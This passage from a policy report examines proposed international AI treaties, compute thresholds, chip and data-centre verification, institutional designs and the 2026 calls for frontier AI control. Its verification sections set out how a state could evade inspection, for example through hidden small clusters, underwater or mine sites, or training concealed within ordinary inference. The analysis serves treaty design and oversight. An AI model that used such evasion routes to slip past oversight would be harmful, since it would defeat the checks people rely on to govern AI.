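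These records leave out undetected breaches. It took defectors to reveal the Soviet programme and an opposition group to reveal Iran's, so a treaty with no known breaches may have been broken without anyone finding out. The records also leave out failed proposals. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, and the arms race went ahead. Because the plan never entered into force, it doesn't appear in a table of years from proposal to treaty, although it may be the closest precedent for what some people now want for AI.

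## What a binding AI treaty would require and how it would be checked

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, observed that many people wanted international rules on AI but few had tried to draft any. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study. They kept the same limits on training in a conference version published in July 2026, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats them.

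### The draft agreement, article by article

Article I commits each party not to build superintelligence and not to let anyone build it on its territory. Parties must also help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent its development in countries outside the agreement. Nobody knows which step towards superintelligence would go too far, so the article also forbids work that materially advances towards it.

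Article II quantifies this by measuring the arithmetic in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP) and comparing groups of chips with the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs a report, approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
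| Keeping AI chips together or networked | Above the capacity of 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would push new training back below the existing frontier. People could keep using the old models. Inspectors cannot recall weights that are already public, but a large upgrade to an old model takes many chips, which is why further training has its own limit. Article II also treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove a developer's intent.

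Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. In an emergency, its director-general can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Under Article IV, a developer planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP must show the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. The run then needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can pause a run that looks worrying and can make exceptions for applications such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

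Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, each party must bring every cluster above the 16-chip limit into a declared facility and register its location, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Each party must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Article VI extends the tracking to chip factories, which must stop making AI chips if nobody can monitor them. Article VII requires continuous checks on how operators use their chips. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

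Limits on chips would fail if researchers kept finding ways to do more with fewer of them, so Article VIII also restricts research. The restrictions cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over scattered sites, and better AI chips. Parties may not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body classes as prohibited, though research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains allowed. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and auditors from both countries could work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that monitoring them seems feasible. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI, and there seems to be no reliable way to find them.

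Article X relies on the parties' own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom parties must offer asylum. It also allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. A serious gap is that a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil. The other side could learn something from a veto, but would still not know what was at the site.

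Article XI gives a party accused of a breach 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and 5 days to explain itself. The council can then demand more monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII allows any party to sabotage or bomb facilities where someone is developing superintelligence, and commits the others not to retaliate. The council reviews the attack only afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that deterrence works better when the treaty states this explicitly. That may be true for a small state with one data centre, but it is much harder to believe that either nuclear superpower would accept an attack on its own soil because it had signed the treaty.

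Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the thresholds still make sense, and Article XIV provides for amendments and a review conference every three years. The agreement has no end date, but Article XV lets a state leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must first hand over or disable its covered chips and its chipmaking equipment, and it remains a legitimate target under Article XII if it then works towards superintelligence. These terms would probably deter governments from joining as much as from leaving. The terms of entry are much vaguer. A country joins by accepting the monitoring, but no article sets the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to enter into force.

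### A conditional treaty and a compute cap

The MIRI draft would halt development until the world knows how to proceed safely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) instead proposes a treaty that would let development continue by default. Above a compute threshold, developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance, whether or not anyone had found a danger. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

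Much then depends on how well auditors can recognise an unacceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues report that most people in the field regard testing as immature, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot do the tasks in a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice to make a weapon. An institute that wanted to pause an expensive training run would have to act on such evidence, over the objections of the developer and perhaps of its government. Miotti and Wasil would avoid the problem by making developers prove that their systems are safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

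The compute-cap treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted in 2023 is a precursor to the MIRI draft. It would impose a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a threshold of 10^21 FLOP and a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to revise it. Sixteen H100s can do that much training in about 18 hours, so the limit would have applied to many university labs. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, the last of which is ten thousand times Miotti and Wasil's threshold. The numbers seem to reflect each proposer's caution more than any knowledge of where danger begins.

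### What inspectors would count, and how

Verification starts with chips because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could count new chips at the factory, follow them to the buyer and compare the sales records with the register. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues would use sales records from the previous few years, compulsory reports from owners, and inspections. Consumer graphics cards may be another gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers only specialised AI chips and does not settle whether anyone could break an agreement with consumer ones.

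The next step is to find the data centres. One H100 chip uses 700 watts, so a site with 100,000 of them would draw 70 megawatts, before cooling and other equipment. Power lines and waste heat on that scale show up in satellite images. A visit would show what the power is for. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting every aluminium smelter, since a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre and could hide one.

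Once inspectors have found the chips, they must work out what the chips are doing. Running a finished model (inference) would remain legal, but training above the limits would not. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together need to exchange data much faster than chips that run one. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between chips, which would allow inference but prevent large-scale training. Operators would also declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check whether the results matched. Cameras and jointly monitored gates would show whether anyone had removed chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider such gates highly feasible and estimate that they could be ready in less than two years.

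Some 2026 research looks for methods that require less trust or less access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, instead of each chip or server. This would produce evidence about declared computers but not hidden ones. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current that a chip draws, which varies with the work it does. A related set of recordings includes training runs concealed within ordinary service to users, a method that a cheating developer might well use. But the measurements come from one chip model, the Nvidia H200 NVL, and a real data centre may contain several.

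*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes power monitoring, cloud companies' records and trade data as ready to use for monitoring, but physical inspection is the only verification method it classes as ready. On-chip meters that count FLOP, mathematical proofs of what a training run did, and remote off switches all need more research. Scher and colleagues expect on-chip tools that could withstand a competent state to take two to five years. Until then, a treaty would depend on physical inspections of data centres.

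The detection times below are rough inferences from the draft's deadlines and from how each method works.

| Object of the check | Who checks, and with what | When a breach might show |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Technical body and national authorities, with factory monitoring and sales records | Within about 90 days, at the next update of the register |
| Large data centres | Intelligence agencies, with satellite images and power data | During construction, over months |
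| Training at declared sites | Resident inspectors, with power and network measurements | Within hours or days |
| Small hidden clusters | Police and customs, with sales records, informants and sting operations | After months or years, if at all |
| Banned research | American and Chinese officials, with interviews and auditors | Unpredictable |

### From chips to days

Suppose a government wants to train a model past the 10^24 FLOP ban with 1,000 H100s. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and about twice as many at the coarser 8-bit precision. Assume that the developer trains in 8-bit and gets half the chip's top speed, which Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic". Each chip then delivers about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes

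10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 11.7 days.

Newer chips are faster. If one does the work of 2.5 H100s, the government needs only 400 of them for the same run. The limit is 16 H100-equivalents, so an owner could keep six of the newer chips outside a declared facility but not seven.

The table repeats the calculation for other clusters and adds 10^26 FLOP, the level at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report their training. It also gives the date by which Scher and colleagues hope to have each size of cluster registered.

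| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | On the register by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

Under the schedule, clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer come under monitoring at about the time they could finish a forbidden run that began on the first day. The schedule also allows two years for the smallest clusters, which contradicts the 120 days that Article V gives parties to register and consolidate everything.

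With 100,000 H100s, a violator could exceed the ban's 10^24 FLOP limit in under three hours, while the complaints procedure allows five days for a reply. Only inspectors or instruments already at the site could catch that. Exceeding the limit would not in itself give anyone a decisive lead, because people already use models trained with more compute. A violator would have to continue far beyond the limit, and the more training it needed, the more time the other parties would have to notice.

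### Better algorithms

A compute threshold is a proxy for what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that, historically, developers have needed only a third as much compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10^22 four years later, and sixteen H100s could train it in nine days instead of two years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same 2024 research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

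The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. At the rate described above, a threshold revised only at the 2023 treaty's yearly meeting would lose two-thirds of its effectiveness between revisions. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would limit the loss to about a sixth. However, the threshold would eventually fall low enough to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

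This is why they also want to restrict research. If the restrictions slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5, the compute needed would take about 11 years to fall a hundredfold, instead of about four. That would help, but the research restrictions are the hardest part of the agreement to check.

Scher and colleagues' draft mainly limits the training of new models and leaves existing ones running, which is probably its most outdated part. In August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence themselves. But companies now use AI agents in their own research, and these agents could look for better algorithms inside a declared data centre, on chips that are legally doing inference. Inspectors would then have to examine what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues accept would be more invasive and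 perhaps impossible.

### Hidden chips

A government will not register a data centre it is using to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists many ways to look for one, including satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections. The paper acknowledges that inspections and similar methods would struggle to find a site that was underwater, or otherwise well hidden and very secretive.

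*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site could in principle support training on the scale of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions, and that other countries could detect it during construction. No single method would rule out such a site, so the study recommends combining several. It concludes that hiding a data center underwater would be much harder than the alternatives. That is only partly reassuring, because one alternative is to hide it in a mine, where builders could disguise the work as mining, generate their own power and maintain the hardware far more easily than on the seabed.

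Smaller sites are easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Sixty-three rooms with 16 H100s each would hold just over 1,000 chips, which would have cost around $32 million in 2025, and each room would use about as much electricity as 16 American homes. The draft forbids networking them for a single training run, but inspectors would have to find them first. Slower links between the rooms would also make training slower than on one large cluster, which is one reason the draft bans research into decentralised training. The chips may already be available, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

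They reply that a secret project also needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk. If algorithms didn't improve, the table above would also be reassuring, since 1,000 hidden H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. But at the historical rate of progress, the capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take a ninth as much compute in two years, and the same hidden chips could then produce it in about four months. So a treaty can tolerate some missing chips if it controls research, or some research progress if it finds nearly all the chips, but it would probably fail if it did neither.

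### Why would a great power sign?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that a crisis or a near miss could create it. MIRI suggests starting with a much smaller step, a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. Secure lines between officials and advance notice of major training runs would follow, then joint tests of verification methods, and only then binding limits. This order would let governments learn whether the inspections work before relying on them for their security.

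David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and points to former enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison, like Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint, works only if both governments already fear the technology.

The MIRI draft mainly offers a state that fears losing its lead the assurance that its rival must stop too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, but they estimate that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In return the United States would get inspectors in Chinese data centres, a veto in the council and the continued use of its existing models. China would get the same inspection rights in American data centres. It would also find chips easier to buy, because Article VI presumes approval for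 sales between members, whereas American export controls now restrict such sales. But the United States could still veto transfers of chipmaking equipment. Smaller countries would have a simpler reason to join, since only members could own large clusters or buy AI chips freely.

The leading state would give up less under the conditional treaty, because it could keep its position as long as its systems passed the audits. That makes the treaty easier for the leader to sign but less attractive to a rival, since the leader would pull further ahead until the institutes ordered a pause. The leader may also worry that a pause would probably affect the most advanced system first.

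The 2023 treaty would hold everyone to the same low cap, so a lead in training large models would lose most of its value. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil separately proposed that year that only a multinational consortium be allowed to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. A leading state could then exchange its lead for a share in the only legal frontier project, though it would have to trust the other members.

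## One international body or many

How many international organisations governments need depends on what they want done. A treaty needs an organisation to run it, and the draft treaties propose different ones. Scher and colleagues would create a technical body under a council led by the United States and China, whereas Scholefield and colleagues would rely on a network of national institutes. Governments can also do some of the work without a treaty, as they already do through a UN scientific panel.

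### Four kinds of institution

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that might have to be done internationally, from building expert consensus to controlling chips, and groups them into four model institutions. The writers included Bengio and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies whose systems such institutions would oversee. The last column of the table partly fills in what the paper leaves implicit.

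| Institution | What it takes in | What it produces | What it needs from states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Published research and expert judgement | Assessments of opportunities and risks | Competent nominees, and a willingness to leave their findings alone |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Expert advice, states' reports, perhaps inspectors' findings | Safety standards, help for regulators, perhaps checks on compliance | Laws that match the standards, and access for monitors |
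| Frontier AI Collaborative | Money, and technology from AI companies | AI systems for countries that lack them | Funding, tight security and peaceful use |
| AI Safety Project | Researchers, compute and access to companies' models | Methods for making AI safer | Funding, and help in persuading companies to open their models |

The model for the commission is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments review the summary of an IPCC report line by line, but any change they make must agree with the scientists' full text. This gives governments a stake in the findings without letting them rewrite the science. The process depends on a large body of research. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite involved 234 scientists from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers. In 2023, research on the risks of advanced AI was thin, and experts disagreed about whether extinction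 was a serious possibility. Ho and colleagues thought a commission worth attempting in most circumstances but doubted that a broadly representative one would reach consensus. A smaller, less formal panel might keep up with the field better.

The governance organisation could monitor states more or less strictly. The least strict option is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement. A stricter option is to check whether national regulators do their job, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does. The strictest would be to inspect data centres. To make states join, countries could refuse to import AI from countries that the organisation had not certified, just as they can close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification. This is close to the trade clause that made the Montreal Protocol work, but it would be hard to use against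 the United States, since much of the world already uses American AI. Ho and colleagues also worry that committees write standards too slowly, because frontier models soon become outdated and widely available. A small club of like-minded states could decide faster, but might then find it harder to bring in the others.

The collaborative resembles Gavi, which pools money to buy vaccines for poorer countries. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues suggest offering the collaborative's technology as a reward for joining a safety agreement. A neutral coalition with its own powerful AI might also make falling behind in a race less frightening. But a collaborative strong enough to have that effect would hold a system that a thief or rogue member would want to copy.

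The safety project would copy CERN, the European physics laboratory, by bringing leading researchers together with a great deal of equipment. Outside researchers can develop tests using the same remote connection as paying customers, but they need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and companies guard those closely. An older model's weights may be enough for some of this research. If the project hired the best safety researchers, it could also leave fewer of them at the companies building the most dangerous systems.

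### The atomic agency as a precedent

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has compared the AI institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested something similar in 2023.

The IAEA grew out of a speech by President Dwight Eisenhower to the UN in December 1953. He offered help with peaceful nuclear energy and proposed that the nuclear powers hand over some of their uranium to an international bank. In return, countries that received help would accept inspection. The agency's statute took effect in July 1957, but its uranium bank in Kazakhstan received its first uranium only in 2019.

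A board of 35 states runs the agency between annual conferences. The outgoing board picks 13 of them, mainly for how advanced their nuclear industries are, and the conference elects the other 22, taking regional balance into account. Most decisions need a simple majority, and no state has a veto. By contrast, the council in the MIRI draft could act only if both the United States and China agreed.

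Inspectors got broad rights only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under the standard agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check its records using their own measurements, cameras and seals. They mostly go where the state has said the material is. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly.

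The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can also ask to visit undeclared sites. In 1993 it asked North Korea for access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported this to the UN Security Council, which urged North Korea to reconsider. The agency had no further powers to use, because it cannot force a state to admit inspectors. In 1997 it introduced an additional protocol that allows visits to more kinds of site at 24 hours' notice, but states choose whether to accept it.

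The nuclear comparison fails most seriously over who gets inspected. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers decide for themselves which civilian sites to open, and the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checks that countries without the bomb are not building one. An AI agency that worked this way would inspect countries with no frontier developer and leave the American and Chinese laboratories alone. Eisenhower's bargain, which offered access to nuclear technology in return for inspections, would not help much either. Such an offer appeals to countries that lack the technology, but the United States and China already have advanced AI. They would have to accept inspectors because each wants to see what the other is doing.

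The IAEA's experience is more relevant to countries other than the AI leaders. If the leaders agreed to limits, a developer could try to avoid them by moving its chips to a third country, and the agency has decades of practice at persuading such countries to open their records to inspection.

### One authority or a regime complex

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether a single organisation would do better than several separate ones. They looked at the history of trade, environmental and other regimes and found considerations on both sides.

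A central body has more political authority, and it saves small states from sending delegations they can't afford to a dozen meetings. But it is slow to set up and hard to change. A company or government that captures it controls the whole system, whereas with several bodies the others can carry on. Strict rules also tend to keep countries out, so a body that tries to combine universal membership with demanding standards may achieve neither.

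Forum shopping, in which a state takes an issue to whichever organisation suits it best, is harder to judge. In the 1980s, rich countries moved negotiations on patents and copyright out of the UN's intellectual property agency and into trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets and later punish violations with sanctions. Many poorer countries ended up with rules they had resisted. A central AI body could prevent such moves, but it would also stop a group of worried states from going elsewhere when one government blocks progress. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but that a badly designed one could be worse because it would be so hard to replace.

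In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argue that AI touches too many subjects and too many rivalries for one institution to govern it. They expect governance to remain fragmented in a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies and agreements with no single authority above them. Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine and colleagues reach a similar position in *Global AI governance* (2024). They point out that a new organisation would face the same conditions that weaken existing ones, including competition between the great powers and disagreement over which risks to prioritise. They would rather give existing bodies more capacity and get them to coordinate.

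Their objection is strong against anyone who thinks founding an agency would create the political will to obey it, but weaker against the MIRI draft, whose supporters accept that the political will must come first. Strengthening existing bodies also helps only with the work those bodies do, and none of them inspects data centres.

Supporters of a single body and supporters of many may have different tasks in mind. Several scientific panels can study the same risk with little downside, and a second opinion is useful. Standards can come from several places if a developer can satisfy them all with the same tests. Inspection is harder to divide, because chips moved from one inspectorate's territory to another's could disappear from both registers. Somebody has to keep a single register, but that need not be a world agency, since the United States and Russia counted each other's missiles under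 New START without one.

### Could the authority itself become dangerous?

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), gives a reason to fear a world government even if its founders mean well. Citizens of past totalitarian states, and eventually some of their leaders, could see that life was better in freer and richer neighbouring countries. A totalitarian world state would have no neighbours, so it might last far longer.

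The MIRI draft would give officials at an international AI agency a say over which research people may publish and who may own more than 16 advanced chips. The agency would be far from a world government, but a country that gained control of it could use these powers against a rival's industry or to hide its own exemption from the rules.

The usual reply to Caplan is that the agency would have a narrow mandate and no army. When North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, for example, the IAEA could only report it. This answers Caplan fairly well, but such an agency could not stop a determined state.

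Another reply is to divide control. If the United States and China each had a veto, neither could turn the organisation against the other. Together they could still turn it against everyone else, and countries such as India and Brazil are unlikely to welcome two governments deciding who may build advanced AI. An elected board like the IAEA's would protect those countries better, but the United States and China would be less likely to join.

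Supporters of a strong authority can also point out that a race may produce the same concentration of power that Caplan fears. If one state or company gets a decisive lead, it will hold that power without any charter, vote or inspector to limit it. This argument is strong if such a lead is likely, but much weaker if AI spreads gradually among many developers.

Caplan's objection applies most strongly to the collaborative among the four institutions in the table, because it would own powerful systems as well as make decisions about them. Keeping it separate from the inspectors would be a sensible precaution. Another would be an expiry date, so that the agency's powers end unless governments choose to renew them. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, presumably because a known end date would encourage everyone to prepare for the end of the pause.

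### What governments have already built

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among the ten that signed that day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and others followed in 2025. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and by the middle of 2025 no signatory had ratified it.

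The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires parties to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limits on capability or compute. It does not cover defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They can either apply its principles directly to private companies or deal with companies by "other appropriate measures". Research is exempt unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. The convention might therefore cover a test like OpenAI's in July 2026, but this is open to legal argument.

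The UN's contribution is closer to Ho and colleagues' commission. Sweden spoke for the five Nordic countries at consultations on it in February 2025 (Permanent Mission of Sweden to the UN, *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations*, 2025). That August, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity and write reports meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The dialogue is an annual meeting where governments and others discuss AI, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither covers military uses. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States one of the two against.

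On 21 September 2026, Guterres welcomed the panel's brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, and urged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel's work, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The brief is roughly the quick, specialised product that Ho and colleagues thought a big representative commission might fail to deliver, though it can do little to sway a government that voted against creating the panel.

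Two days later the Security Council held the meeting at which Amodei, Altman and Bengio asked for shared reporting of AI incidents. The Council had first discussed AI in July 2023. A briefing creates no obligations, but the choice of forum matters because the Council is the only part of the UN that can impose duties on every member. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. The Council could likewise require states to adopt Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons, without a treaty for them to ratify. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council could hardly be used to restrain the leading developers' home governments.

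### The Call for Control and its sequels

Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the official text, which contains three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
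2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

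The leaders' wording is cautious, asking states only to explore an institution that would do much of what Ho and colleagues' governance organisation does. Their request to companies needs legislators, because a company cannot make a test mandatory for its competitors. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the leaders did not specify the thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out that they did not propose slowing AI development.

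The Finnish president's page of 21 September lists 22 names from the European Commission and 20 countries: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister are both on the list. The next day Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, or someone may have counted Finland twice.

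The absent countries matter more than the exact number of signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries that did. The signatories could set up an institution among themselves, but it would have few frontier developers to inspect.

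AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights organisation, objected to seeking a global agreement. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said negotiations would take years while the companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions. Only two authorities would need to act, but this would do nothing about developers in China. Governments can also prosecute companies while they negotiate an agreement.

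Seven weeks later France produced its own text, the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron announced after a video meeting on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September appeal among the efforts it builds on. The participants promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, the six initial signatories were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All but France had already signed the September appeal. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but their countries were not among the six.

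OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral also signed the Paris Call and promised mechanisms to shut their models down, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, although the French safety group CeSIA said that the text lacked enforcement power. The Élysée's announcement gave no timetable and no penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Two weeks later Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles, dpa-AFX reported. If governments adopted that condition, the Paris Call would have something like the import rule that Ho and colleagues envisioned.

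Britain, which had stayed off the September list, agreed with Norway on 12 November to explore cooperation on AI. According to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, this could include closer dialogue to promote "more complementary and interoperable international AI governance" and sharing best practices on testing. The plans are tentative, but countries can evidently start discussing joint work on testing before they agree on an institution, as Roberts and colleagues would expect.

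Guterres returned to the subject on 23 November at the summit in Barbados, asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that he spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents, and helping countries to test AI in local conditions. He did not want identical rules everywhere. By the close of the summit, the formal call was for states to "begin discussions". A year would be very fast, since the IAEA took three and a half years and the Montreal Protocol about four. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to that timetable.

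## Summits and talks between heads of government

Leaders often coordinate without a treaty. Their officials meet in advance to find out what each side can accept. When the leaders meet, their governments either issue a joint text that all of them have approved or publish separate summaries of the conversation, called readouts. Officials are then supposed to work out the details, but sometimes they never meet again.

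Heads of government can agree on a summit declaration much faster than a treaty because no parliament has to ratify it. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty but can approve a declaration alone, and the next president can ignore it just as easily.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It committed the signatories to little beyond identifying shared risks, developing their own policies and meeting again, but rival governments had at least agreed on how to describe the danger. Participants also backed an international scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs.

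South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the following summit. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no thresholds. France called it the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement that dealt largely with access to AI, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. Within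 days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

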